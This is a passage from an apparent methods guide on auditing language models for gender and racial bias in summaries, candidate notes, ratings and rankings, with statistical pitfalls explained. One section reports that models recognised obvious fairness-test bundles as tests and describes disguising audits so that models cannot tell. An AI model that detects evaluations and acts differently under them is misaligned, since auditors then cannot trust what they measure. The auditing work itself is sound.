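The balance also treats a certificate as equal to three years of leading a team. An auditor could ask judges to rate the importance of each fact, or could instead observe which facts people choose to mention. Nenkova and Passonneau's *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* takes the second approach with the Pyramid method, which was developed to score summaries of news stories without assuming that there is one ideal summary.

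They divided several human summaries of the same story into summary content units, which are statements no longer than a clause. Different wordings of the same statement count as one unit, and its weight is the number of summaries that contain it. In one example, all four writers reported that two Libyans had been accused of the Lockerbie bombing, but only three dated the indictment to 1991. The first unit therefore has a weight of 4 and the second a weight of 3. The score is:

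pyramid score = total weight of the units in a summary ÷ highest possible total for that number of units

Suppose ten recruiters write notes from a résumé with the name removed. Nine mention the team, eight the delays, seven the budget, six the software, five the employment gap, three the training and two the award. Mark's four facts have a total weight of 9 + 8 + 7 + 6 = 30, the highest possible for four facts, so his note scores 1. Claire's note leaves out more of what recruiters consider important. Its five facts have a total weight of 25 out of a possible 35, so it scores 0.71.

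Nenkova and Passonneau found that scores depended heavily on who wrote the reference summaries when there were fewer than five. One summary's score fell from 0.76 with three references to 0.52 with nine.

Equal pyramid scores don't rule out bias. If two units have the top weight and four have the next, six different summaries of four units all get a perfect score. A model could consistently write one of them for men and another for women. In *The Pyramid Method*, Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown wanted a measure that allowed summaries with different content to be equally good. An auditor can use the weights to judge how much an omission matters, but still needs a mention rate for each fact.

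### Who appears in a summary

Steen and Markert had a related question about news, which was whether a person's sex affects their chance of appearing in a summary. In *Bias in News Summarization*, they defined three kinds of bias. To measure the first, inclusion bias, they compared the odds of inclusion for the two sexes:

inclusion bias = [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₂ ÷ (1 − p₂)] − 1

Here p₁ is the share of people of one sex in the articles who also appear in the summaries, and p₂ is the share for the other sex. The score is zero when the two shares are equal. The higher share is always p₁, so the score is never negative and doesn't show which sex the model favours.

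They made 20 versions of each of 683 news articles, randomly making half the people in each version male and half female. The seven models scored between 0.00 and 0.04. To check that the measure could detect bias, they instructed one model to focus on women, and its score rose from 0.04 to 0.71. The same formula also works for facts. The invented mention rates of 62% and 48% for the budget give a score of 0.77, close to the 0.71 of the model instructed to focus on women.

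Hallucination bias concerns people who appear in the summary but not in the article. With two sexes, the formula is:

hallucination bias = share of the more common sex − 0.5

Llama 2 70B added 259 men and 26 women, which gives 259 ÷ 285 − 0.5 = 0.41, close to the maximum of 0.5. All seven models added more men than women. Much of this imbalance arose because the models restored real names that the researchers had replaced, such as those of politicians from the time of the article, most of whom were men. For résumés, an auditor could compare how many strengths a model invents for each name.

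Representation bias covers any other systematic difference. Steen and Markert hid the names and pronouns, then checked whether each summary was more similar to summaries of versions with the same sex or with the other sex:

distinguishability = 2 × share of summaries matched to the correct sex − 1

BART, an older summarising model, scored up to 0.24, meaning 62% of its summaries matched the correct sex. The score doesn't show how the summaries of women and men differ, so the researchers had to read them. One version of BART described women as the "first woman" or "first female" to hold a post 23 times, but called a man the "first man" only once.

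They also showed why an auditor needs the same source under both names. They simulated one summariser designed to favour mentions of men in sports stories and of women in family stories, and another that picked sentences at random. Measured against an equal split between the sexes, the sexist summariser scored 0.02 on CNN articles and the random one 0.15, where a lower score is meant to indicate less bias. The random summariser scored worse because the articles mentioned men more often, while the sexist one's extra mentions of women in family stories made up for the shortage elsewhere. Adjusting for the overall mix of men and women in the articles put these two in the right order, but a summariser that selected by topic alone still scored worse than the sexist one.

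### Coverage of groups and speakers

A summary of many reviews or speeches can neglect a whole group of authors. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, split each summary into single facts and used a model to estimate how likely each document was to support each fact. A document's coverage is the average of these probabilities. Their first measure, Equal Coverage, compares the groups within one summary:

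Equal Coverage = average over groups of |coverage of all documents − coverage of the group|

Suppose a summary of an equal number of positive and negative reviews has a coverage of 0.4 for the positive reviews and 0.2 for the negative ones. The overall coverage is 0.3, and each group differs from it by 0.1, so Equal Coverage is 0.1. A higher Equal Coverage score means the summary is less fair, despite the name.

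If the next summary favours the negative reviews by the same amount, it also scores 0.1. Their second measure, Coverage Parity, averages each group's differences over all the summaries before removing the minus signs, so here the differences cancel and the score is zero. If every summary favoured the positive reviews by this amount, Coverage Parity would also be 0.1. Comparing the two measures distinguishes a consistent preference from one that changes between summaries. Li and colleagues found that almost all of the 13 models they tested consistently favoured some groups.

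Coverage here is the share of the summary that a document supports, so it doesn't measure how much of the document the summary includes. A review with two common complaints and eight unusual ones could have high coverage even if the summary left out the eight unusual ones.

Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, came closer to measuring what summaries leave out of each source. They had five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, summarise 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. Another model then read only the summary and reconstructed what each speaker had said. The researchers compared each reconstruction with the original speech using BERTScore, which matches words by meaning. They measured inclusion by recall, which is how much of the speech has a match in the reconstruction, and hallucination by precision, which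 is how much of the reconstruction has a match in the speech.

They showed why this is needed with an invented debate about doughnuts between three speakers. When they used BERTScore to compare the whole summary with the whole debate, a summary that left out one speaker scored 0.71, higher than a legitimate paraphrase at 0.62. Scoring speaker by speaker put the paraphrase ahead, but only by 0.56 to 0.51, so BERTScore still penalises rewording almost as heavily as leaving a speaker out.

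In the real debates, models tended to neglect speakers in the middle, though GPT-5 did this much less than the others. Instructing the models to give everyone equal attention did not help, but summarising each speech separately before combining the summaries did. The Claude models also included more from left-of-centre parties. Because the parties gave different speeches, this could reflect what the speakers said rather than which party they belonged to. A stronger test would give a model the same speech under two party labels.

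### Mentioning a fact and giving it weight

A model could mention the employment gap in every note about Mark and every note about Claire, yet lower only Claire's score because of it. Mention rates would show no difference. To measure how much a fact affects the score, a researcher has to vary the fact.

Randomised profiles do this. In real résumés, people who led teams have often managed budgets too, so it is hard to tell which of the two raised a score. If a researcher includes or removes each fact independently, the twelve facts make 2¹² = 4,096 résumés, or 8,192 with two names, and a random sample of these is usually enough. A regression then estimates the weights:

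score = baseline + Σ(wᵢ × factᵢ) + d × name + Σ(vᵢ × factᵢ × name)

Each fact is coded 1 if the résumé includes it and 0 if not, and the name is coded 0 for Mark and 1 for Claire. The weight of fact i is wᵢ for Mark and wᵢ + vᵢ for Claire, and d is the effect of Claire's name when the résumé includes none of the facts. If w is −0.5 for the employment gap and v is −0.3, the gap lowers Mark's score by 0.5 points and Claire's by 0.8.

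Hoffmann and colleagues used this method in their study of invented freelance developers. The summed weights of the separate attributes explained 90% of the variation in Gemini's scores. An unsuitable set of technical skills lowered a developer's score by 0.7 points, and a preference for remote work lowered it by 0.5 when the client needed somebody on site.

A mismatch over part-time work had no significant effect on the score, even though the model sometimes discussed it. In one explanation, the model wrote that the schedule "can be adjusted during negotiations".

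Weights can also show that the judges misclassified a fact. Many people would consider a low daily rate a strength, but charging less than the client's budget lowered a candidate's score. In one explanation, the model suggested that a low rate might indicate limited experience. An auditor who had listed a low rate as a strength would have counted that mention in the candidate's favour.

The vᵢ terms showed small differences between Arabic and European names that largely cancelled out in the average scores. The researchers tested only one model, so other models may weigh these facts differently.

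### Facts, words and distances

The methods answer different questions, and some need much more preparation than others.

| Method | Detects | Misses | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention-rate gap | Facts that appear more often under one name | Order, tone and the fact's effect on a score | A list of facts, many matched pairs and a label for each fact |
| Balance of strengths and weaknesses | A selection that favours one name | A swap between two strengths | Ratings by judges who can't see the name |
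| Pyramid score | Omission of facts that most writers include | Different selections of equal weight | At least five human reference texts |
| Group coverage | Groups whose documents a summary neglects | Which facts it left out | Group labels and a model that judges support |
| Randomised profiles | How much each fact changes a score | What the text mentions | A score and many versions of the record |
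| Word list | More frequent use of chosen words | Context and words not on the list | A list that suits the texts |
| Weighted log-odds | Words that differ, including unexpected ones | Whether the facts or only the wording changed | A lot of text, and new text to confirm the result |
| Embedding distance | An overall change in meaning | What changed and whom it helped | An embedding model and reruns |

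Very few published studies of bias count individual facts. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Do Not See Age*, come close. They had three models summarise the studies behind 44 medical reviews, and counted how many of the age descriptions in each published review's abstract also appeared in the model's summary:

retention = age descriptions from the abstract that the summary contains ÷ all age descriptions in the abstract

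With the standard prompt, Longformer, an older model, retained 95% of them in reviews about older adults but only 45% in reviews about younger adults. Its BERTScore, a general similarity score, barely reflected the difference, at 0.81 for one group and 0.80 for the other. But each group had only about 15 reviews, on different subjects, which could explain some of the gap. The figures for invented descriptions are less reliable, because two of them exceed 1 even though the paper defines them as proportions.

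Steen and Markert also counted directly, but they counted people rather than facts about a person. Fox and colleagues checked individual facts without comparing groups of patients. Arcuschin's team recorded whether explanations cited each attribute, but only for attributes that had affected decisions. Trix and Psenka counted job titles in recommendation letters but didn't know who had held one.

The other studies of models' letters, summaries, feedback and hiring rationales relied mainly on proxies for which facts were mentioned. Rickman's counts of health terms came closest to counting facts, but several terms can refer to one condition. Nghiem and colleagues used broad task categories, Keita and colleagues counted types of adjective, Wan's and Tan's teams classified sentences or compared word frequencies, and Du's team measured embedding distances. None of them reported how often a model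 mentioned each available fact under each name, so their results can't show how much of the bias they found lies in which facts the models mentioned.

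## What a change of name does and does not test

Most of the language model experiments described so far changed the name on a record, sometimes along with the title and pronouns, and compared the results. The facts stay the same, and each record gets either every name or a random one, so a difference can't come from the candidates' careers. The method also resembles how deployed systems are used, because résumés usually include a person's name but rarely their race.

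But a name can also suggest a person's class, age or origin, and some readers don't pick up the race at all.

### What else a name signals

Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked 7,881 people in the United States which race or ethnicity they associated with a series of names. Respondents identified Black names chosen mostly by less educated mothers, such as DaShawn and Tanisha, as Black 91.8% of the time. For names that highly educated Black mothers favour, such as Nia, the figure was 59.5%. Respondents also identified a Black first name as Black more often with a surname like Washington (82.5%) than with one like Becker (66.5%).

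An audit that used "Nia Becker" might find no discrimination because readers didn't realise she was Black. Gaddis points to three audits of how employers treat degrees from for-profit colleges, which were conducted at similar times and in many of the same cities but reached different conclusions about racial discrimination. One, which paired generic or White first names with Black surnames, found none. Auditors can avoid this problem by testing the names first, but fewer than one in five of the 89 audits Gaddis reviewed had done so. For a language model, the auditor can ask the model in a separate session which group it associates with each name.

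Class is harder to deal with. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers inferred it from names. But when Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) surveyed 11,530 people about 1,000 names for *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, respondents thought that people with Black or Hispanic names had less education and lower incomes. Even when told that the person had a degree from a state university, respondents placed Black names in a lower class than White ones. The gap was smaller for Ivy League degrees but remained. These surveys prompted people to think about class, which a job application does not.

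An auditor can choose names that signal different races but otherwise suggest similar people. Elder and Hayes (2023), in *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, published ratings of 336 first names on 26 social and personal characteristics. The ratings varied widely even among names of the same race and sex. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, a test of how models distribute charitable aid, used their database to find 84 full names that clearly signalled a race, then kept the five in each combination of race and sex that were closest to average in perceived competence and hard work. Among the names kept, average perceived competence differed between races by only 0.13 points on a five-point scale. Auditors can also vary class separately, as Crabtree and colleagues suggest, so that each name appears with signs of a richer background in some versions and a poorer one in others.

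Names also suggest age, because they go in and out of fashion. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had five small models choose which of two names better fitted a sentence. All five favoured women's names and popular names, four favoured names from the 1980s over names from the 2010s, and three favoured White names. Some of the sentences mentioned a 45th birthday or a retirement account, where an older name is a sensible guess. So the study shows that models infer age from names, but not that they would treat an older applicant differently. Auditors can avoid differences in implied age by taking all their names from the same birth years.

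A name can also sound foreign, as Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) point out in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. If that might make an employer worry about work permits, the auditor can state in every version that the applicant has the right to work.

Even well-matched names can mislead if there are too few of them. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) used 80 versions of each résumé to compare Indian surnames associated with protected castes and tribes with other surnames, and found no overall effect on scores. Yet DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored one surgeon's résumé 30 under the name Rahul Damor, which suggests a protected group, and 70 under Rahul Tiwari. Nemotron-3-Ultra scored a lawyer's résumé 78 under Sneha Yadav, which also suggests a protected group, and 55 under Sneha Jha. The researchers picked out these pairs afterwards, but an audit with only one pair of names could have used either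 and reported a large bias against protected groups or in their favour.

The remedy is to use many names and repeat the analysis, leaving out one name at a time. Suppose an audit uses five women's names, and four of them have the same mention rate as the men's names while the fifth has a rate 20 percentage points lower. The average gap is four points, but it disappears when the auditor drops the fifth name. When Vohra and Ravikiran removed each of their 40 names in turn, none of their main results changed much.

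Real records also signal identity through details other than the name, such as a women's college, a Black fraternity or the dialect of an essay. If Claire's résumé lists her as captain of the women's football team, putting Mark's name on it creates a contradiction. Deleting the team leaves a weaker signal than a real record would contain, and names already changed essay feedback less than stated identities did. Lukk cites a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues in which models described African Americans positively when asked about them openly, but made very negative associations when only dialect signalled race.

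An auditor can vary the name, the college and the club separately, as Keita's team did with names and descriptions, and replace each with something equally impressive. For example, the captain of the women's team would become the captain of the men's. The auditor can also write the same content in two dialects, although a difference between the assessments might partly reflect a judgement about the writing.

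### Whether race can change while everything else stays the same

Researchers often define the effect of race on a decision like this:

effect = average of [Y(Black, x) − Y(White, x)]

Y is the outcome, such as whether a note mentions a gap in employment. The first item in each bracket is the race that the decision-maker perceives, and x is everything else about the case. The formula assumes that x can stay the same when the perceived race changes.

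Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, rejects the assumption that race is a label a researcher can detach from an otherwise identical person. She argues that slavery, immigration law and segregation created racial categories, and that those categories affect what a person's other characteristics mean to an observer. She also argues that calling something discrimination judges it as well as describes it, so identifying discrimination requires an account of what the categories mean in society and a moral theory of fair treatment, neither of which a causal estimate can supply.

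In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) apply the argument to the perception of race. A prosecutor who perceives a suspect as Black may at the same time form beliefs about the suspect's income or criminal record. If researchers hold those beliefs constant, they may remove part of the effect of perceiving race. If they don't, they can't assume that the whole effect is what the law means by disparate treatment. Researchers have to decide which influences count as discrimination, and many do so implicitly. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want them to state and defend these assumptions, not to abandon empirical tests.

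A reader who sees the same fourteen-month gap on Claire's and Mark's résumés might assume that Claire had a baby and that Mark lost his job, and so in effect judge two different gaps. Such assumptions also complicate matching names on class. If people discriminate against Black applicants partly because they assume those applicants are poor, matching the names on class will hide some of that discrimination.

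A name swap measures a model's response to a signal. The auditor knows exactly which words changed, so whatever the model inferred about Claire's gap came from her name. This is enough to show that identical records led to different notes because of the name, and to disprove a vendor's claim that names don't affect its product. Neither conclusion requires a theory of race or sex.

A name swap alone can't show whether a model reacted to race, class or age. It also provides little evidence about Black applicants whose names don't signal their race. They are probably the majority, since Gaddis found that only 18.9% of Black children born in New York between 1994 and 2012 had distinctively Black first names. Finding no difference doesn't rule out disparate impact, and a difference isn't always unfair, because a person's sex can affect what a symptom in a care record means. The objection therefore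 limits what an auditor can conclude, but the measurement itself is sound.

### Ratings, rankings and equal shares

The result of a name swap can also depend on whether the model rates requests one at a time or ranks them. FairFund-Bench, released in July 2026, contains 600 invented requests for help with rent, medical costs or education, and Lukk tested 14 models on it. When the models rated one request at a time from 1 to 5, Black, Hispanic and Asian claimants scored 0.05 to 0.09 points higher than White ones. When the same models ranked several requests, Asian claimants came 0.067 places behind White ones and Hispanic claimants 0.044 places behind, though the Hispanic gap could be chance. Black claimants showed no gap.

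The models also divided $10,000 between claimants. When four requests differed only in the name, the typical model gave everybody the same amount every time. When the requests also described different situations, it gave equal amounts only 2% of the time, and the average gap between White claimants and the other groups rose from $36 to $121.

Even $121 is less than 5% of the average share of $2,500. Part of the increase may be noise. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of its direction, so chance differences don't cancel out. These differences become larger once a model stops dividing the money equally. The benchmark has no groups of four claimants of the same race, which would have shown how much of the gap was noise.

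In September 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal between ratings and rankings also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated applications, made yes-or-no decisions about them, or ranked four at a time with ties allowed. The researchers compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White ones, and women with men, in each domain and format. None of the 36 comparisons was significant after a false discovery correction. Black applicants did get slightly higher ratings than White ones in hiring (by 0.047 points) and lending (0.045), about half the gap that Lukk found.

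### Disguised bundles and planted disparities

For the rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran used four kinds of bundle, each with four applications. They later showed the models some of these requests in a new session and asked what each request had been for. The table gives the share of bundles that the models called a test of fairness or bias.

| Bundle | Applications | Names | In the model's own words | From a list of options |
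|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent | Identical | One from each racial group | 89% | 100% |
| Irrelevant detail | Identical except for a hobby or neighbourhood | All from one group | 89% | 100% |
| Disguised | Of different quality | One from each racial group | 2% | 70% |
| Placebo | Of different quality | All from one group | 5% | 74% |

The models nearly always recognised the transparent audits. Asking the models to choose from a list of options overstates how often they recognised the other audits, since they also chose "a test of fairness" for 74% of placebo bundles, which contained no racial difference.

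The models gave all four applicants the same rank in every transparent bundle, so the ranking test couldn't measure a preference. They did the same when the applicants differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't show that the models were hiding a preference. Four equally qualified applicants should get the same rank, and the models may have split the aid money equally for the same reason. Lukk notes that they rarely split it equally when otherwise identical requests gave different causes of hardship, but a cause of hardship, unlike a hobby, may be relevant to who should get help.

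A disguised bundle avoids ties by including applications of different quality. The researchers balanced these across bundles so that no race had better applications overall. In a simple version, four bundles would look like this:

| Bundle | Strongest | Second | Third | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
| 2 | Black | White | Asian | Hispanic |
| 3 | Hispanic | Asian | White | Black |
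| 4 | Asian | Hispanic | Black | White |

A model that ranked only on quality would give every group an average rank of 2.5. If it instead moved the Black applicant in bundle 2 from first to second place, the average for Black applicants would be 2.75. The comparison isn't visible in any single bundle, because each one looks like an ordinary set of applicants. The researchers used the same method to balance the order in which the applications appeared.

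A finding of "no difference" is only convincing if the method could have detected a difference. To check this, the researchers added artificial gaps to the triage rankings and measured how much of each gap their analysis recovered.

| Gap planted | Gap recovered | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
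| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The method reliably detected gaps of 0.25 or more but couldn't distinguish the two smallest gaps from zero. The gap Lukk reported was only 0.067. With extra data, the researchers ruled out a penalty of that size for Black applicants in the hiring rankings, but they couldn't rule one out for lending or triage.

Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect was 0.049, but the two estimates are too uncertain to show which is larger. Other models have much stronger order effects, which don't always favor the applicant listed first. The small models that Bhetwal and colleagues tested were 2.5 to 22 times as likely to choose the first name as the second, while all four models in the study of Indian surnames were more likely to pick the stronger of two résumés when it came second. An auditor therefore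 has to rotate the order, because no fixed correction would suit every model.

Vohra and Ravikiran also made a mistake that shows why the record has to stay fixed. When they tested two rewordings of the rating instructions, their schedule accidentally put Black names on weaker applications, and Black applicants seemed to score about 0.4 points lower than White ones under both wordings. When they compared the same applications under both sets of names, the difference almost vanished.

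The two studies together don't establish that models generally favour minorities in ratings and penalise them in rankings. Vohra and Ravikiran reran the original aid requests on their five models and found gaps in the same directions, but both gaps could be due to chance. Something about the aid requests may explain the reversal, or Lukk's ban on ties in the rankings may have contributed. The studies do show that an auditor should test every format an employer or lender plans to use. The prompts should also be realistic. Vohra and Ravikiran's were minimal, and in earlier hiring tests, prompts with details about an employer brought out larger gaps.

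Their models also returned only numbers, with no explanations, so the lack of a difference in scores doesn't show that the models would have written about the applicants in the same way.

### Hiding the test in written assessments

An auditor of written notes can avoid showing the model an obvious comparison by requesting one note at a time. In their own words, the models in Vohra and Ravikiran's study never described a single-application request as a fairness test. If the system handles several candidates at once, the auditor can give it four different résumés and request a note on each. The auditor should rotate the names so that every résumé appears equally often under each name and in each position. The auditor then compares how often notes on the same résumé mention each fact under Mark's name and under Claire's.

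Placebo bundles would rotate four men's names in the same way, to show how much the notes change when the name changes but the candidate's sex does not. Afterwards, the auditor can show the model some of the requests and ask what they were for, without suggesting an answer.

The auditor can also easily plant a disparity. Suppose 200 of 400 notes about Claire mention her budget. The auditor deletes it from 40 of them, which lowers the mention rate from 50% to 40%, and mixes the edited notes with the others before anybody marks them. The measured gap between Mark and Claire should move by about ten percentage points in Mark's favour. To test for framing, the auditor could soften the fact instead of deleting it.

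Editing finished notes tests the marking and the statistics, but not whether the prompts can bring out a bias in the model. To test that, the auditor can instruct a model to leave out the budget when the candidate is a woman, much as Arcuschin's team instructed one to favour certain loan applicants. A model may follow such an instruction more consistently than it would show a bias of its own, so the auditor should also have it leave out the budget only some of the time.

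The planted gaps should include the smallest one that would matter in practice. In the earlier example, where the notes disagreed about the budget in 34 of 100 pairs, the margin of error was about 11 percentage points. Reducing it to five points would take about 500 pairs.

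## Statistical errors that create or hide a difference

An auditor who keeps the record fixed and chooses names well can still find a bias that doesn't exist, or miss one that does, by analysing the results incorrectly. The errors below are easy to make, and most are simple to correct.

### Gaps that ignore direction

Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, had five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, explain decisions about jobs, medical triage, credit and legal risk. Each of 80 prompts came in two versions that differed only in the person's identity, which made 400 pairs of explanations. Veldanda compared each pair on eight measures, such as length, sentiment and reading level, using the absolute difference:

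gap = |score of explanation A − score of explanation B|

The typical absolute gap was significantly above zero on all eight measures. But an absolute gap can't be negative, so any variation pushes the average above zero. If Mark's explanation is eight words longer than Claire's in one pair and eight words shorter in the next, the signed differences average zero, but the absolute gaps average eight words.

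We can work out the result before seeing any data. The paper used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks n differences by size and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. If positive and negative differences were equally likely, this sum would average n(n + 1) ÷ 4, with a standard deviation of √[n(n + 1)(2n + 1) ÷ 24]. When every difference is positive, the sum is always n(n + 1) ÷ 2, the largest possible. For 400 non-zero gaps:

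z = (80,200 − 40,100) ÷ 2,314 = 17.3

This gives a p-value of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶⁷ whatever caused the gaps. If four of the eight measures tie for the smallest p-value, the paper's false discovery correction doubles that figure to 2.7 × 10⁻⁶⁷, the value Veldanda reports for four measures. The other four have slightly larger p-values, as we would expect if a few of their gaps were zero, because the test drops zeros.

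The effect sizes have the same problem. Each is the average gap divided by the standard deviation of the gaps. They range from 0.46 to 0.86, but normally distributed random differences around zero would give a higher value, about 1.3 (0.80 ÷ 0.60). Making every gap a hundred times larger would not change the effect size. The paper's values are lower than 1.3 because a few gaps were very large. For length, the average gap was 29.9 words, while the median was 13.5.

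Veldanda also reported signed differences, which are more informative. Explanations for women were 17.3 words longer on average than those for men and gave more distinct reasons. Explanations for Muslims gave fewer distinct reasons than those for Christians and had a slightly higher reading level. Only these four of the 25 comparisons had p-values below 0.05, and chance alone would produce one or two. Veldanda did not correct for multiple comparisons. With only four results below 0.05, a result would need a p-value of 0.008 or lower to survive a false discovery correction. The finding that explanations for Muslims gave fewer reasons had a p-value of 0.032, so it would not survive, and it came from just eight prompts.

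The paper acknowledges that the sample for religion was small, that names signal more than one trait and that no people rated the explanations. It also found that telling two of the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to treat everybody equally, did not significantly reduce the differences in length, tone or vocabulary. Veldanda suggests that training built these differences into the models. But the instructions would also have had little effect if most of the differences had nothing to do with identity.

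An auditor looking for bias for or against a group should test signed differences. Absolute differences can measure instability, but only when compared with the differences from same-name reruns or from name swaps within a group.

### A flip rate can hide a real gap

Auditors can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that a model is fair because a name swap changes its output no more often than a rerun does. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, show why this doesn't follow. For anything with two outcomes, such as whether a note mentions a fact:

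flip rate = average noise floor for the two names + (difference between their mention rates)²

Suppose a model mentions the budget in 50% of notes about Mark and 40% of notes about Claire. Two notes about Mark will disagree 50% of the time (2 × 0.5 × 0.5), and two about Claire 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), for an average noise floor of 49%. A note about Mark and a note about Claire will disagree 50% of the time. The ten-point gap in mention rates therefore raises the flip rate by only one point. An auditor who measured the noise floor only for Mark would find no increase.

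The noise floor also varies too much for an auditor to assume a value. Bellibatlu and colleagues reran identical clinical cases on six models and found that decisions changed in 2.5% to 23.7% of comparisons, depending on the model. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) tests whether flip rates exceed a fixed 5%, a threshold some of those models would have exceeded even with no change of name. It also compares name swaps with random word substitutions in the same part of the text, which is a better baseline. But only a signed test, such as McNemar's, shows whether the flips favour one name.

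### Testing many facts at once

Suppose an auditor has 100 independent notes about Mark and 100 about Claire, and the model mentions every fact half the time under both names. The gap for any one fact will still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) = 0.07, or 7 percentage points

With twelve facts, the largest gap will typically be 13 or 14 points. If the facts vary independently, there is a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) that at least one will falsely appear to differ at the usual 5% threshold.

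Holm's method is stricter than a false discovery correction, because it limits the chance of even one false finding. Both methods sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare each with its own limit. Here are invented results for the five facts with the smallest p-values out of twelve:

| Fact | p-value | Holm limit | False discovery limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment gap | 0.001 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 |
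| Training | 0.006 | 0.0045 | 0.0083 |
| Award | 0.011 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 |
| Budget | 0.016 | 0.0056 | 0.0167 |
| Delivery delays | 0.041 | 0.0063 | 0.0208 |

Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 12, the next with 0.05 ÷ 11, and so on. The auditor stops at the first p-value above its limit, so only the employment gap is significant. The false discovery limits are 0.05 × rank ÷ 12, with the smallest p-value ranked first. The auditor finds the last p-value within its limit and accepts that fact and every fact with a smaller p-value, which makes four. The budget passes only because three other facts have smaller p-values. If its p-value were the smallest, its limit would be 0.0042 and it would fail. A false discovery correction suits a search for facts worth investigating, while Holm's method is safer for an accusation about one particular fact.

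Correcting for multiple tests can change what a study concludes. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini act as editor and reviewer for ten scientific papers under invented authors' names. In one set of 40 tests, the reviewer seemed more likely to recommend rejecting Black authors at prestigious universities (p = 0.027), but Holm's correction raised that p-value to 0.914. One result that remained significant after correction was that women fared worse relative to men at less prestigious universities than at prestigious ones, in both quality scores and rejection recommendations.

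### Adding up many small differences

If an auditor averages the absolute gaps into one measure of bias instead of testing each fact, chance differences inflate the result. In the example, the average gap between Mark and Claire would be about 5.6 points even though the name has no effect. With 400 notes per name, it would be about 2.8 points, so a model would look half as biased just because the auditor had tested it more.

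Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019), in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, found this problem in research on speeches in the US Congress. They defined partisanship as how easily a listener could guess a speaker's party from the phrases used. Their data had 508,352 different phrases, many of which one party used more often by chance. The obvious measure counted these chance differences as partisanship, which made recent speech look no more partisan than past speech.

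Random errors can only bias the estimated size of a gap upward. Errors in opposite directions don't cancel once their signs are dropped, so by Jensen's inequality, the average estimated size is at least as large as the true one. Removing rare phrases did little to reduce this bias, which remained significant even without 99% of the phrases.

One of their solutions was to judge each speaker's phrases using only what other speakers had said, so that a phrase one person happened to repeat could not count as evidence about that person's party. Their preferred method instead shrank the estimated party differences towards zero. With that method, the chance of correctly guessing a speaker's party from a one-minute speech was 54% in 1873–75, 57% in 1989–90 and 73% in 2007–09.

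Gentzkow and colleagues also checked each measure by assigning parties to speakers at random. A listener should then guess the party correctly only 50% of the time, but the obvious measure still came out far above that. An auditor of notes can run the same check with a permutation test, like the one on the lengths of résumé summaries. If the real average is 6.5 points and the shuffled ones average 5.6, only about 0.9 points could be due to the name, which is well within chance for twelve facts. Shuffling whole notes also accounts for short notes having to leave out one fact to include another.

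The other safeguard is to split the notes in half, as Tan's team could have done with the comments on essays. The auditor uses the first half to record which name's notes mention each fact more often, then measures the gap in that direction in the second half. If the budget came up more often for Mark in the first half but more often for Claire in the second, the gap is negative. When names make no difference, these gaps average zero.

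*How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* recommends an even split by default, and says the most important rule is to use the second half only once. An auditor who revises the list of facts after seeing the test results, then tests again, loses the protection of the split. The categories, example texts and analysis plan should be final before anyone opens the second half, and a third party can hold it until then.

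The paper also gives a less obvious reason for splitting. In its example, four people answer a question after a random half of them receive a treatment. Their answers cover either two topics or four, depending on who was treated. A researcher who takes the categories from the answers would therefore measure different things depending on who was randomly chosen for treatment, which makes it unclear what the study estimates.

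Splitting the notes between finding a difference and testing it leaves fewer for each task. An auditor of a language model can generate more notes, but should also use new résumés for the test, because new notes on the old résumés can't show whether the finding applies to other people.

### Errors by the labeller

An auditor with thousands of notes will probably have a language model label the facts each note mentions. Suppose the model catches 90% of the mentions in Mark's notes and 80% of those in Claire's, and never marks a fact that is absent. If 60% of the notes in each set mention the budget, the labelled rates will be 54% for Mark (0.9 × 0.6) and 48% for Claire (0.8 × 0.6), so the labelling errors create a six-point gap.

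Hiding the names doesn't stop a checker from missing more mentions for one person than for another. The model that wrote the notes may describe Claire's budget more vaguely, and a vague mention is easier to miss. A difference in framing would then look like a difference in evidence selection.

Errors that are equally common for both names make a real gap look smaller:

measured gap = true gap × (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

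If a classifier has a catch rate of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a true gap of 14 points would appear as about 11. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) describes the classic correction, which is to divide the measured gap by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, here 0.8.

High overall accuracy is no protection against errors that differ between groups. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated 10,000 medical records in which a drug had a true effect of 1.0 on side effects (in log-odds), and compared three labellers:

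| Labeller | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
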